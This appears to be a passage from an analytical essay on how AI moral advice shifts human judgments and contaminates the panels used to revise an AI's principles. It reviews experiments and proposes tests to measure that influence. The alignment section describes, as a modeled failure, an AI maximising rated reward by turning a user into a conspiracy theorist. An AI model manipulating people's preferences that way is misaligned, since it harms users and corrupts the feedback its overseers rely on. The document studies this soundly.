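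Landes and colleagues designed their three studies to test whether people defer to advisers. One sign of deference would be that people follow advisers they respect more readily than advisers they don't. In the first study, with 189 people, the adviser was either ChatGPT or "Frederick Shields", a supposed philosopher with a PhD. Participants rated Shields more reliable than ChatGPT (57.6 against 51.1 out of 100) but moved no further toward his advice than toward ChatGPT's.

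In the second study, with 490 people, the researchers tried harder to create a bad adviser. Participants first asked an AI for help with problems of their own choosing. For half of them, the researchers had told the AI to give useless answers. For example, it advised one person with lazy teammates to try interpretive dance and potted plants. These participants rated its advice at −33 on a scale from −50 to 50, while the other half rated theirs at 38. All participants then read sensible advice on a dilemma they had already judged, and it changed both groups' judgments by about the same amount.

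Answers in this study changed by an average of 18.5 points on the 100-point scale. That figure counts movement in either direction, so it includes shifts away from the advice and variation that would have occurred anyway. The study's regression results imply an average net movement toward the advice of about 13 points.

So the AI's track record hardly mattered, but participants might still have been following either its reasons or its bare recommendation. The third study separated these two possibilities. All 663 participants received selfish advice, such as to break the promise to the uncle and sell the laptop for $100 more. One group read sensible reasons. A second read only the recommendation, with a neutral summary of the dilemma added to make the text equally long. A third read absurd reasons, such as the claim that laptops become sentient and might feel unappreciated if they sell for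 only $200.

The study found no evidence that sensible reasons persuaded people more than the recommendation alone. Absurd reasons pushed people against the recommendation, a result the researchers hadn't predicted and treat with caution. They conclude that people defer case by case, accepting a recommendation if it "seems good enough" and rejecting it if something in it is plainly wrong.

The finding about sensible reasons is less certain than it sounds. If the groups were equally large, the reported averages imply that people moved about 10 points with sensible reasons and 7 without. The margin of error on this 3-point difference runs from roughly −1 to 7, so sensible reasons could have doubled the effect without the study detecting it.

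Krügel, Ostermaier and Uhl (2025) report a similar result from a larger experiment in *ChatGPT's advice drives moral judgments with or without justification*, since published as *Justification optional*. In May 2023, they showed people the bridge version of the trolley problem with one of ChatGPT's answers from the previous December. Some participants saw the full answer, and others saw only the sentence with the recommendation. The researchers attributed the advice to either ChatGPT or a moral adviser. The analysis covers the 1,269 people who could say afterwards who had advised them and what the advice was. The table shows how many thought it right to push the stranger.

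| Source and form of the advice | After advice to push | After advice not to push |
|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT, with an argument | 70% | 27% |
| ChatGPT, without an argument | 77% | 23% |
| Moral adviser, with an argument | 75% | 18% |
| Moral adviser, without an argument | 78% | 19% |

The argument made no significant difference for either source. The gaps of 43 to 59 percentage points would mean an influence weight of 0.43 to 0.59, far above most other estimates. The weight is this high partly because the researchers chose a dilemma on which people's answers respond strongly to advice, and partly because they excluded everyone who hadn't taken in the advice.

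Krügel and colleagues suggest that people welcome any advice that gets them out of a painful dilemma, then justify their choice. Among those who followed the advice, people who thought it came from ChatGPT attributed less moral authority to their adviser than people who thought it came from a moral adviser, but they rated the same text as more plausible. They may have made up for their adviser's lower authority by thinking better of its advice.

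Both experiments show that a recommendation can change people's judgments without any stated reasons, but not that people ignore reasons. People already know the arguments for $100 and for keeping a promise, so a bare recommendation may prompt them to think of those arguments themselves. The arguments given in the experiments were also only a few sentences long. People may respond differently in long conversations like those in the experiments by Lyu and colleagues, but nobody has repeated those experiments with the reasons removed.

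### Eight definitions of alignment

*AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (Carroll, Foote and colleagues, 2024) expresses several of these standards mathematically. It starts from the Markov decision process, the usual model of an AI that acts step by step. This model consists of the possible states of the world, the actions the AI can take, a rule for how actions change the state, and a reward for each step. The paper adds the person's cognitive state, meaning everything that affects how she evaluates what happens, including her preferences, beliefs and emotions. The AI's actions can change this state too, and each cognitive state has its own reward function.

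The best policy for the AI depends on which version of the person scores the outcome. Carroll and colleagues call a situation normatively ambiguous if no single policy is best according to every version the person could become. In their main example, an AI can show Bob conspiracy theories. At first he hates this and scores it −100, but it turns him into a conspiracy theorist, who scores each further step at +100. His total is positive from the third step on, so an AI that maximizes the sum of the ratings he gives at each step converts him.

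Most people side with the original Bob. But the same numbers could describe a man who dreads exercise until his AI coach gets him into the habit, and in that case many would side with the man he becomes. The mathematics doesn't show which version of a person has the better claim. Carroll and colleagues compare eight definitions of alignment, each with its own answer to that question.

| Definition | Whose evaluation counts | Main trouble |
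|---|---|---|
| Real-time reward | The person at each moment | The AI gains by making her easier to please |
| Final reward | The person at the end | Her earlier objections count for nothing |
| Initial reward | The person at the start | Her first view may be locked in |
| Natural shifts reward | The person as she would have become without the AI | The AI can't help her improve on that |
| Constrained real-time reward | The person at each moment, if the AI leaves her development unchanged | Often only inaction qualifies |
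| Myopic reward | The person now, ignoring later steps | Some manipulation pays off at once, and the AI is less capable |
| Privileged reward | One version that the developer considers correct | Someone has to choose it |
| ParetoUD | Every version she could become | Often only inaction qualifies |

A person's view before contact with the AI corresponds to the initial reward, and the view they would reach through informed reflection corresponds to a privileged reward. According to Carroll and colleagues, current RLHF comes closest to the final reward, because people rate an answer after it has affected them.

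A less obvious fault of the initial reward is that an AI can change a person's values by serving the ones she started with. They illustrate this with an example adapted from the philosopher Derek Parfit, in which a man named Derek wants above all to be a poet, even if it won't make him happy. An AI that serves this ambition encourages him to become one, but he then hates the life and would score every further step at −10.

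The last definition, ParetoUD, is the paper's own proposal. A policy is "unambiguously desirable" if every version of the person finds it at least as good as the AI doing nothing. Among these policies, the AI should choose one that can't be improved for any version without making it worse for another. This allows the AI to influence the person, but only when all versions agree that it helps.

In the judge's case, suppose any answer is worth 15 points more to her than a refusal, minus one point for every point between the AI's position and her view. If her view could end up anywhere from 40 to 52, the AI can take any position from 37 to 55 without leaving any version of her worse off than a refusal would. The second requirement narrows this to between 40 and 52. But if the AI could bring her to 80, no position is acceptable, because the version of her at 40 wants nothing above 55 and the version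 at 80 wants nothing below 65. The AI would have to refuse even if it didn't intend to persuade her, because its position must be acceptable to every version of her it could produce. A more persuasive AI could produce a wider range of views in her, so it would be allowed fewer positions.

Carroll and colleagues acknowledge that doing nothing may often be the only option left, and suggest that people should then consider whether to build the system at all. Doing nothing can still affect people who ask for moral advice. A daughter whose AI refuses to answer may conclude that the question is taboo, or ask another company's chatbot.

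The model also can't directly represent the standard of an endorsed process. Each version of a person scores what happens in the world but can't score how she came to hold her preferences. Carroll and colleagues list this as a limitation. They remain cautiously optimistic because people help one another acceptably without a theory of which version of a person to serve.

### Governing how preferences form

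All of this assumes that the judge had a view of her own before the AI influenced it. *Constructive Alignment* (Kanwal and Tran, 2026) argues that people build their preferences through interaction with other people, tools and institutions, and that even asking about a preference helps to create it. In a classic experiment by Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky, people favored a medical treatment more when they read its survival rate than when they read its death rate, although the odds were the same. On this view, the judge's 40 came from her parents, her country's laws and the wording of the developer's question, so it is no more her own than the 52.

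That is a good reason not to treat the earlier view as beyond question, but it doesn't make the AI's influence harmless. The 12-point difference between the two views is a real effect, whatever produced the initial 40. The AI's influence also differs from that of the judge's parents because the panel was testing the AI's principles.

Kanwal and Tran conclude that developers can't prevent AI from changing preferences, so they should govern how it does. They distinguish what the AI does from how its designers arrange the interaction. If an app shows the AI's answer before asking for the user's verdict, part of the resulting shift is the designers' doing, and they could remove that part by changing the order, without retraining the AI.

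They then propose five constraints on an AI that tries to improve people's well-being. The AI shouldn't create lasting conflict between a person's short-term wants, goals, identity and deeper values. The person should endorse the outcome in retrospect. The AI should keep its influence on her preferences within limits, and it shouldn't increase her factual errors. When it is unsure what she wants, it should keep her options open.

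The rule about factual errors is the easiest to apply to the daughter's case. An AI breaks it by playing down the chance that the father will find out, but not by accurately describing how swindlers work. The AI could still steer the judge without breaking the rule, by telling her only the true facts that favor reading the email.

Like the final reward, the retrospective test is flawed because it relies on the person's view at the end, which the AI may have changed. Someone who has become a conspiracy theorist, for example, would endorse that change. An AI could also satisfy the requirement of inner harmony by talking the daughter out of her guilt about spying on her father.

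The limit on influence compares the person with how she would have developed under some reference, such as minimal intervention or, in education, a human tutor. If *D(t)* is the distance between the two in round *t*, the AI must satisfy

D(t) ≤ δ in every round, and D(1) + D(2) + … ≤ B

Kanwal and Tran intend the first limit to restrict the speed of change, but as written it restricts the total distance at any time, so someone who learned slowly from an AI for ten years could break it. The second limit penalizes changes that last. If the judge stays at 52 when she would otherwise be at 40, she uses up 12 points of the budget every round. A budget of 60 is gone after five rounds, even if she changed her mind because she learned something true.

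Kanwal and Tran present their constraints as a starting point and don't settle which distances, limits and reference to use. They concede that a reference without intervention is a poor guide where people's existing preferences reflect discrimination or addiction. Someone still has to decide which changes are improvements, but the constraints would at least put that decision in writing, where others can dispute it.

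### Would the judge have followed the opposite advice?

A developer revising principles can use a narrower standard, because the panel's verdicts only have to test those principles. A verdict doesn't test them if the judge would have agreed with whatever the AI recommended.

In the experiment by Krügel and colleagues, 77% approved of pushing the stranger after ChatGPT recommended it without an argument, and 23% approved after it recommended the opposite. If nobody did the reverse of what ChatGPT advised, then 23% would approve either way, 23% would disapprove either way, and 54% would follow the advice. A developer who asked only people who had received the favorable advice would record a large majority for pushing, even though the people whose answer didn't depend on the advice would be evenly split.

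By this standard, a change of mind counts as the AI's doing to the extent that opposite advice would have produced the opposite change. The change of mind of the judge who took the AI's word about swindlers counts, but that of the judge who checked the claim and found it true does not, because she would have rejected a false claim that swindlers are slow.

Some cases are less clear. There are good arguments both for the father's privacy and for his protection, so a careful judge who hears only one side may reasonably move toward it. The standard would count her change of mind as the AI's doing. That seems right for this purpose, since her verdict depends on which side the AI presented, and hearing both would remove that dependence.

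The standard doesn't settle whether a change of mind was good for the person. A developer also can't easily apply it to views that a whole public has absorbed over years from an AI that always took the same side, because nobody has heard the opposite advice.

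## Testing and protecting a running loop

### Showing some judges the AI's answer

A developer can directly measure how much its panel's verdicts depend on the AI's advice by showing the AI's answer about the father's email to a random half of the judges and asking all of them for a verdict. If the AI is at 80 and the average verdict is 40 without its answer and 52 with it, the answer closed 12 points of a 40-point gap, so λ is 0.3.

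The size of the panel limits what this experiment can detect. For a 5% risk of a false alarm and an 80% chance of noticing a real gap, each group needs

n = 2 × (1.96 + 0.84)² × (standard deviation / gap)²

With a standard deviation of 25 points, detecting a 12-point gap takes about 69 judges per group. Detecting a 4-point gap, which a λ of 0.1 would produce here, takes about 613. Measuring λ precisely takes more judges than detecting it. With 69 judges per group, an observed gap of 12 points is compatible with any λ from about 0.09 to 0.51. Estimating λ to within 0.05 takes about 1,200 per group.

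The experiment needs fewer judges if they all give a verdict before half of them see the AI's answer, because the developer can then adjust for differences between people. Rehren and Sinnott-Armstrong found a correlation of 0.66 between ratings of the same dilemmas a week apart. At that correlation, groups of 69 could shrink to about 39, and groups of 613 to about 350. But people who have committed to an answer may be less willing to change it, so this version may underestimate λ for people who see the AI's answer first.

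*Just Put a Human in the Loop?* (Schroeder, Roy and Kabbara, 2025) reports a similar comparison with 410 people who labeled excerpts from community discussions by theme. When people worked alone, the majority chose 40% of the labels that GPT-4 had chosen. When they saw GPT-4's labels as suggestions, the majority chose 81% to 87% of them, even when they were told that the suggestions came from an AI. The number of excerpts labeled with one theme, basing decisions on data, rose from 4 to 19.

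GPT-4's accuracy, measured against the majority's labels, rose from 0.47 to 0.79 even though its own labels hadn't changed. A developer who measured an AI's agreement with a panel this way would see much of the disagreement disappear without having revised anything.

A single value of λ may not fit every case. In two studies with 1,925 people, Ikeda (2024, *Inconsistent advice by ChatGPT influences decision making in various areas*) found that ChatGPT's advice influenced many but not all decisions, and had less effect on those based on negative emotions. According to *Annie, Are You Okay?* (2026), people often discount advice further from their first judgment, although clinicians have followed algorithms they strongly disagreed with. The developer therefore needs to test a range of cases, with the AI's advice at different distances from the judges' first judgments.

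This experiment misses influence from earlier everyday use, because both groups have already been exposed to it. Suppose years of conversation with the AI have moved people from 40 to 70. The judges who see the AI's answer say 73 and the others say 70. The developer correctly finds that one more answer has a λ of 0.3, but mistakes 70 for the view people would hold without the AI's influence. The developer would also need about 1,090 judges per group to detect the 3-point gap, so the test is weakest when the AI has already persuaded almost everyone.

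### Starting from different principles

To find out whether people's own views move, a developer has to run the loop for more than one round. It can train one version of the AI at 80 and another at 0, and give each to a separate group of people who have used neither. Each group's verdicts then revise only its own version. With λ at 0.3 and full revision, the AI's positions are:

| | Fixed views, start at 80 | Fixed views, start at 0 | Moving views, start at 80 | Moving views, start at 0 |
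|---|---|---|---|---|
| After one revision | 52 | 28 | 52 | 28 |
| After two | 43.6 | 36.4 | 52 | 28 |
| After three | 41.1 | 38.9 | 52 | 28 |
| Endpoint | 40 | 40 | 52 | 28 |

The second round separates the two possibilities. With 50 judges per group, the margin of error on the difference between the groups is about 10 points, which is small enough to tell 24 from 7. The test has to use the developer's real revision rate, because if each revision closed only half of the gap, the endpoints for moving views would be 58.5 and 21.5.

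A difference that lasts a few rounds may not be permanent. If people return a tenth of the way to their old view in each round, the difference takes six or seven rounds to halve. A difference can also have a cause other than a change in people's views. Fybish and Susnjak note that repeated retraining can reach different stable points from different starts, and a committee with only two wordings to choose from can keep whichever one it began with. In that case the AI and its panel still disagree at the end, whereas they agree if the panel's views have moved.

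The test also has a practical drawback, because an AI at 0 would tell every worried daughter never to look. Having paid volunteers discuss invented cases would reduce the harm. Starting at 60 and 20 would reduce it further, but would also halve the differences the developer is trying to detect.

The test can't reveal a part of the AI's position that the developer has set. With a developer weight of 0.5, a preferred position of 80 and no change in people's own views, both versions settle at 63.5, so they agree with each other while both being 23.5 points too high. If people's own views move as well, both groups eventually reach 80. They then get the best possible result on the test because they agree completely, even though the bias is as large as it can be.

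A better sign of a fixed part is that further revision doesn't close the gap between the AI and the verdicts. If people's own views are fixed, dividing that gap (here 16.4 points) by 1 − λ gives the AI's real distance from those views.

### Calculating the influence from successive versions

Hardt's *Retraining Seeks Stable Signals* contains a method that needs no experiment, only the AI's positions in three successive versions. If people's own views and λ stay constant and each revision closes the whole gap, every change in the AI's position is λ times the change before it. The positions 80, 52 and 43.6 give changes of −28 and −8.4, so

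λ = −8.4 / −28 = 0.3

own view = (52 − 0.3 × 80) / (1 − 0.3) = 40

The developer could then set the AI to 40 without waiting for the loop to settle. To combine many cases, Hardt multiplies the two changes in each case, adds up the products, and divides by the sum of the squared first changes, so cases in which the AI moved a lot count most.

The calculation goes wrong if the developer forgets how it made its revisions. Closing half of the gap each time gives positions of 80, 66 and 56.9, whose ratio is 0.65, although λ is 0.3. A developer weight of 0.5 gives 80, 66 and 63.9, and the formula then produces an "own view" of 63.5 when the actual one is 40. The developer can avoid both errors by comparing each verdict with the position people were hearing when they gave it. In both examples, people answered 52 when the AI was at 80 and 47.8 when it was at 66. The verdict moved 4.2 points when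 the AI's position moved 14, which gives a λ of 0.3 and an own view of 40.

The result is also sensitive to noise. With 50 judges per case and a standard deviation of 25, one case gives λ to within about ±0.35. Twenty similar cases with separate judges would reduce that to about ±0.08. More data doesn't help if λ depends on the distance between the AI's view and the judges' own view. Suppose the judges' own view is 40, and λ is 0.3 when the AI is 40 points away and 0.5 when it is 12 points away. The AI then goes from 80 to 52 to 46, and the method estimates λ as 0.21 and the judges' own view as 44.

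The method fails when people's own views have moved. The positions are then 80, 52 and 52, and the changes are −28 and 0. The formula gives a λ of 0 and an own view of 52, so a developer would conclude that the AI had no influence and that people had always thought 52. But λ was actually 0.3, so the second revision should have lowered the AI's position by 8.4 points. It didn't because the judges' own view had risen by 12 points, and 70% of that rise, also 8.4 points, went into their verdict and canceled the drop.

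Hardt warns that the ratio no longer isolates the model's influence if that influence or people's own views change over time. Changes unrelated to AI cause the same problem. If a wave of frauds raised people's own view by 10 points between the first and second panels, the estimate of λ would fall from 0.3 to 0.05.

A developer can catch this failure by also running the randomized experiment. If showing people an answer still moves them but the series of positions implies no influence, their own views have probably shifted. The experiment must then show people an old answer of 80, because showing them 52 when they already think 52 changes nothing.

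### Comparing people by how much they have used the AI

A developer can look for the effect of everyday use by comparing the verdicts of heavy and light users. Suppose heavy users average 56 and light users 43. The AI may have caused the 13-point difference, but heavy users may also be younger or live further from their parents. People who already agreed with the AI may have used it more because they liked its answers. The developer can adjust for traits it has recorded, such as age and education, but not for those it hasn't.

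Usage logs are a better way to sort people by exposure to the AI than asking who feels influenced. In the experiment by Teng and colleagues, participants found the persuasive chatbot no more convincing than the one that made small talk. A short break from the AI doesn't make a heavy user equivalent to a light one, since about three quarters of the shift Lyu and colleagues measured remained after two weeks.

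Verdicts recorded before deployment make the comparison stronger. If heavy users went from 42 to 56 and light users from 38 to 43, heavy users moved 9 points more. That difference measures the AI's effect if the two groups would otherwise have changed equally. But the comparison treats the light users' 5-point change as unrelated to the AI, and some of it may have come from the AI through friends and newspapers.

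A staged release deals with most of this, because the developer can randomly choose who gets the new version first. Suppose half of the users keep an AI at 80 for six months while the other half get one at 52. If λ is 0.3, their verdicts will differ by 8.4 points, which takes about 139 judges per group to detect. This comparison measures the effect of months of ordinary use, rather than the effect of an answer shown during a panel. It misses any influence that both versions share, including any from before the release.

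The developer has to make the comparison before the loop settles, while successive versions still differ. *Identifying Predictions That Influence the Future* (Gower-Winter, Krempl and colleagues, 2024) reports the same limit for an automated test. Ordinary monitoring can show that data have changed but not whether the model caused the change. The test therefore replaces the model's predictions with a fixed pattern, reverses the pattern at regular intervals, and checks whether the incoming data follow the reversals. Changes with outside causes usually won't follow them.

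In simulations, the method raised a false alarm in 0% to 20% of runs, and it became less sensitive when it shared the stream of cases with a model that had already settled. It has not been tested on a real system, and it requires giving some people deliberately wrong outputs. For moral advice, a developer could instead alternate between two answers it considers defensible.

### Keeping advice out of the verdict

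The easiest protection is to collect all verdicts before the judges see any of the AI's answers. The developer must then use those first verdicts, because the AI can still sway people after they have recorded one. In *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026), pathology experts made their own estimates first, yet the AI's advice had an average weight of 0.51 in their final estimates, and it influenced them whether it was better or worse than their own. Many of the cadets studied by Tossell and colleagues also changed their first answers.

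Asking a judge for her verdict before the AI advises her protects the verdict from advice given during the panel, but not from what she absorbed from the AI before then. It also excludes anything true and useful that the AI might have told her. A developer can record a second verdict after the advice, revise the principles based on the first, and compare the two to see how much the advice changed her judgment.

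An AI could also withhold its opinion on questions under revision. It might explain to the daughter the reasons for and against reading the email and leave the choice to her. Omitting only the reasons wouldn't help, since Krügel and colleagues found that a recommendation without reasons influences people just as much as one with them. A balanced answer should have less influence than a one-sided one, but the AI still chooses which considerations to mention, and someone who urgently needs advice gets less of it.

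An AI that withholds advice on some questions may have more influence on others. Wolczynski, Liel and colleagues (2026), in *The Differential Effects of AI Abstention on Advice Acceptance*, gave 455 people eight personal finance decisions. The AI advised some participants on all eight and gave the others no advice on two of the first six. Participants who rated their own financial skills highly accepted 53% of the advice on the last two decisions if the AI had withheld advice earlier, and 38% if it hadn't. The remaining participants accepted 68% and 73% respectively, a difference that wasn't significant.

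The researchers had told participants with the sometimes-silent AI that it would give advice when its input seemed useful, which may have made the advice it did give more credible. The decisions were financial, but the result is a reason to measure λ again after making an AI more reserved, especially among confident judges.

### Cases and verdicts from outside the loop

Developers can take cases from court records, complaints to ombudsmen or old advice columns instead of having an AI write them. People then have to find the cases, remove names and check the facts, and few older cases involve an AI's own conduct.

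There is indirect evidence that this would broaden what the panel considers. In *The Pluralistic Moral Gap* (2025), the ten values language models cited most often made up 82% of the values in their explanations of moral judgments, compared with 35% for people's top ten. A model that writes cases may draw on the same narrow set of concerns, though the study looked at explanations, not cases.

The developer can also draw on verdicts from outside the loop by reserving a fixed share of every revision for protected verdicts. These are either stored from before deployment or newly collected from people with little exposure to the AI. Suppose people's own views move, the first panel has answered 52, and the protected verdicts average 40. With a 20% share, the AI moves to 49.6, and people's views then move back toward 40 by 6% of the remaining distance each round, so the distance halves in about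 11 rounds. With a 50% share, the AI moves to 46 and the distance halves in a little over four rounds.

A developer worried about influence should keep the protected verdicts and let the others expire, although old verdicts can steady a loop that swings back and forth. Hardt analyzes language models trained on a mixture of fresh human text and text from earlier models. Any fixed share of fresh text eventually removes the effect of the first model, but keeping all the old generated text makes this much slower. With 20% fresh text, 11% of the original error remains after ten rounds if each round uses only new material. If the developer keeps everything, and the initial collection is as large as one round's additions, 66% remains.

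Stored verdicts also preserve old errors, such as a prejudice against daughters managing their fathers' finances, and they stay the same when events change people's views. Suppose a wave of frauds raises people's own view to 62, nothing else changes that view, and λ is 0.3. If half of each revision is based on the stored verdict of 40, the AI settles at 49, 13 points below people's own view.

New verdicts from people with little exposure avoid this problem, but such people are becoming rare and may be unusual in other ways. *Holdout sets for safe predictive model updating* (Haidar-Wehbe, Emerson and colleagues, 2022) studies a medical version of the problem. A score estimates a pregnant woman's risk of pre-eclampsia, a dangerous complication involving high blood pressure, and doctors give aspirin to women at high risk. The aspirin prevents some cases, so a new score trained on the results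 would underestimate the risk. The paper proposes a holdout set, a randomly chosen group of women whose doctors never see a score.

The hospital has to create this group in advance. Women who had a score but received no treatment can't replace it, just as people who happen not to use a chatbot aren't a true holdout for a revision loop. Haidar-Wehbe and colleagues concede that the women in the group lose the benefit of the score, but argue that a holdout is often still more ethical because without one the errors affect everyone. Under their assumptions, the total cost grows with the population to the power of two thirds, so eight times as many patients means only four times the cost.

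A revision loop needs few judges who haven't been exposed to the AI's opinions. If judges' own views have a standard deviation of 25 points, 600 judges are enough to estimate the average to within 2 points. Keeping them unexposed for years is harder. A developer might pay volunteers to use a version that gives no opinions on selected subjects, which would be easier for them than giving up the AI. They would still hear its opinions from friends, and they would also have to avoid other companies' chatbots.

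### Faster revision and more than one AI

If people's own views move, a developer can limit the damage by revising quickly. Closing the whole gap at each revision ends at 52, while closing half of it ends at 58.5. Revising quickly requires more frequent panels and training runs, and leaves less time to review each change. It also copies sampling error into the principles, because the average of 50 verdicts has a margin of error of about 7 points and a full revision moves the AI by the whole error. Where people react against the AI, full revisions can also make it swing back and forth.

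Using several AIs could help if they disagree. Suppose equal numbers of judges consult AIs at 80, 50 and 20, and λ is 0.3. The average verdict is 43, compared with 52 if everyone consults the AI at 80. But models from different companies may be too similar for this to work. Machidon, Centa Strahovnik and colleagues (2026), in *Agreement Is Not Alignment*, collected verdicts on 500 moral cases from people and from versions of Claude, Gemini and ChatGPT. The models agreed with one another 91% of the time, and the people agreed with one another 88% of the time. The models also cited more similar principles. On everyday moral cases, the overlap was 0.69 on a scale from 0 to 1, compared with 0.42 for people.

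*Ordinary, Reasonable Chatbots* (2026) attributes such similarity to overlapping training data and similar training methods, so combining models brings little. In *The Pluralistic Moral Gap*, the best single models' share of negative or positive judgments on a dilemma differed from the human share by an average of 25 percentage points, and a council of several models still differed by 22. However, *Differences in the Moral Foundations of Large Language Models* (2025), a small study, found that models from different companies differ systematically in the weight they give to different moral concerns. A developer would have to check that the models disagree on the cases its panel will judge.

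Several AIs may be worse than one if they all agree. In *More Isn't Always Better*, Tsuchiya and Baba (2026) had 348 people predict strangers' incomes, whether defendants would reoffend, and whether someone would want a second date. Some participants had one AI adviser and others had three or five. The table shows how often people switched to the single AI's answer, or to the majority answer of three AIs, after disagreeing with it.

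| | One AI | Three AIs, all agreeing | Three AIs, one dissenting |
|---|---|---|---|
| Income | 54% | 84% | 44% |
| Reoffending | 33% | 56% | 28% |
| Dating | 43% | 63% | 35% |

The cases on which all the AIs agreed may also have been clearer, but the pattern suggests that adding a second and third AI reduces influence only when one of them disagrees. Five advisers made people no more accurate than three, and some participants found disagreement confusing. For moral cases, a developer could guarantee disagreement by having one AI argue the other side, though this could make a weak position look as strong as a good one.

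### Which test detects which failure

No single test covers every way a loop can go wrong. The verdicts recorded before deployment come closest, and a developer can't collect them afterward.

| Test | Detects the current AI's influence? | Detects own views that have moved? | Detects a part fixed by the developer? | What can mislead it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Showing random judges the AI's answer | Yes, for advice given in the test | No | No | Too few judges, or an AI that already agrees with them |
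| Starting from different principles | Yes, in the first round | Yes, from the second round | No | Principles with only a few possible wordings |
| Hardt's method | Yes, if own views are fixed | No, it gives a λ of 0 | Only if the developer also uses the verdicts | Outside events, noise, a λ that varies with distance |
| Comparing heavy and light users | Yes | Yes, but can't separate it from passing influence | No | Other differences between the groups |
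| Staged release | Yes, where the versions differ | Only if the difference outlasts the old version | No | Users of the two versions talking to each other |
| Comparing with verdicts from before deployment | Yes | Yes, but can't separate it from passing influence | Yes, as a gap between the AI and the old verdicts | Changes of view that have nothing to do with AI |
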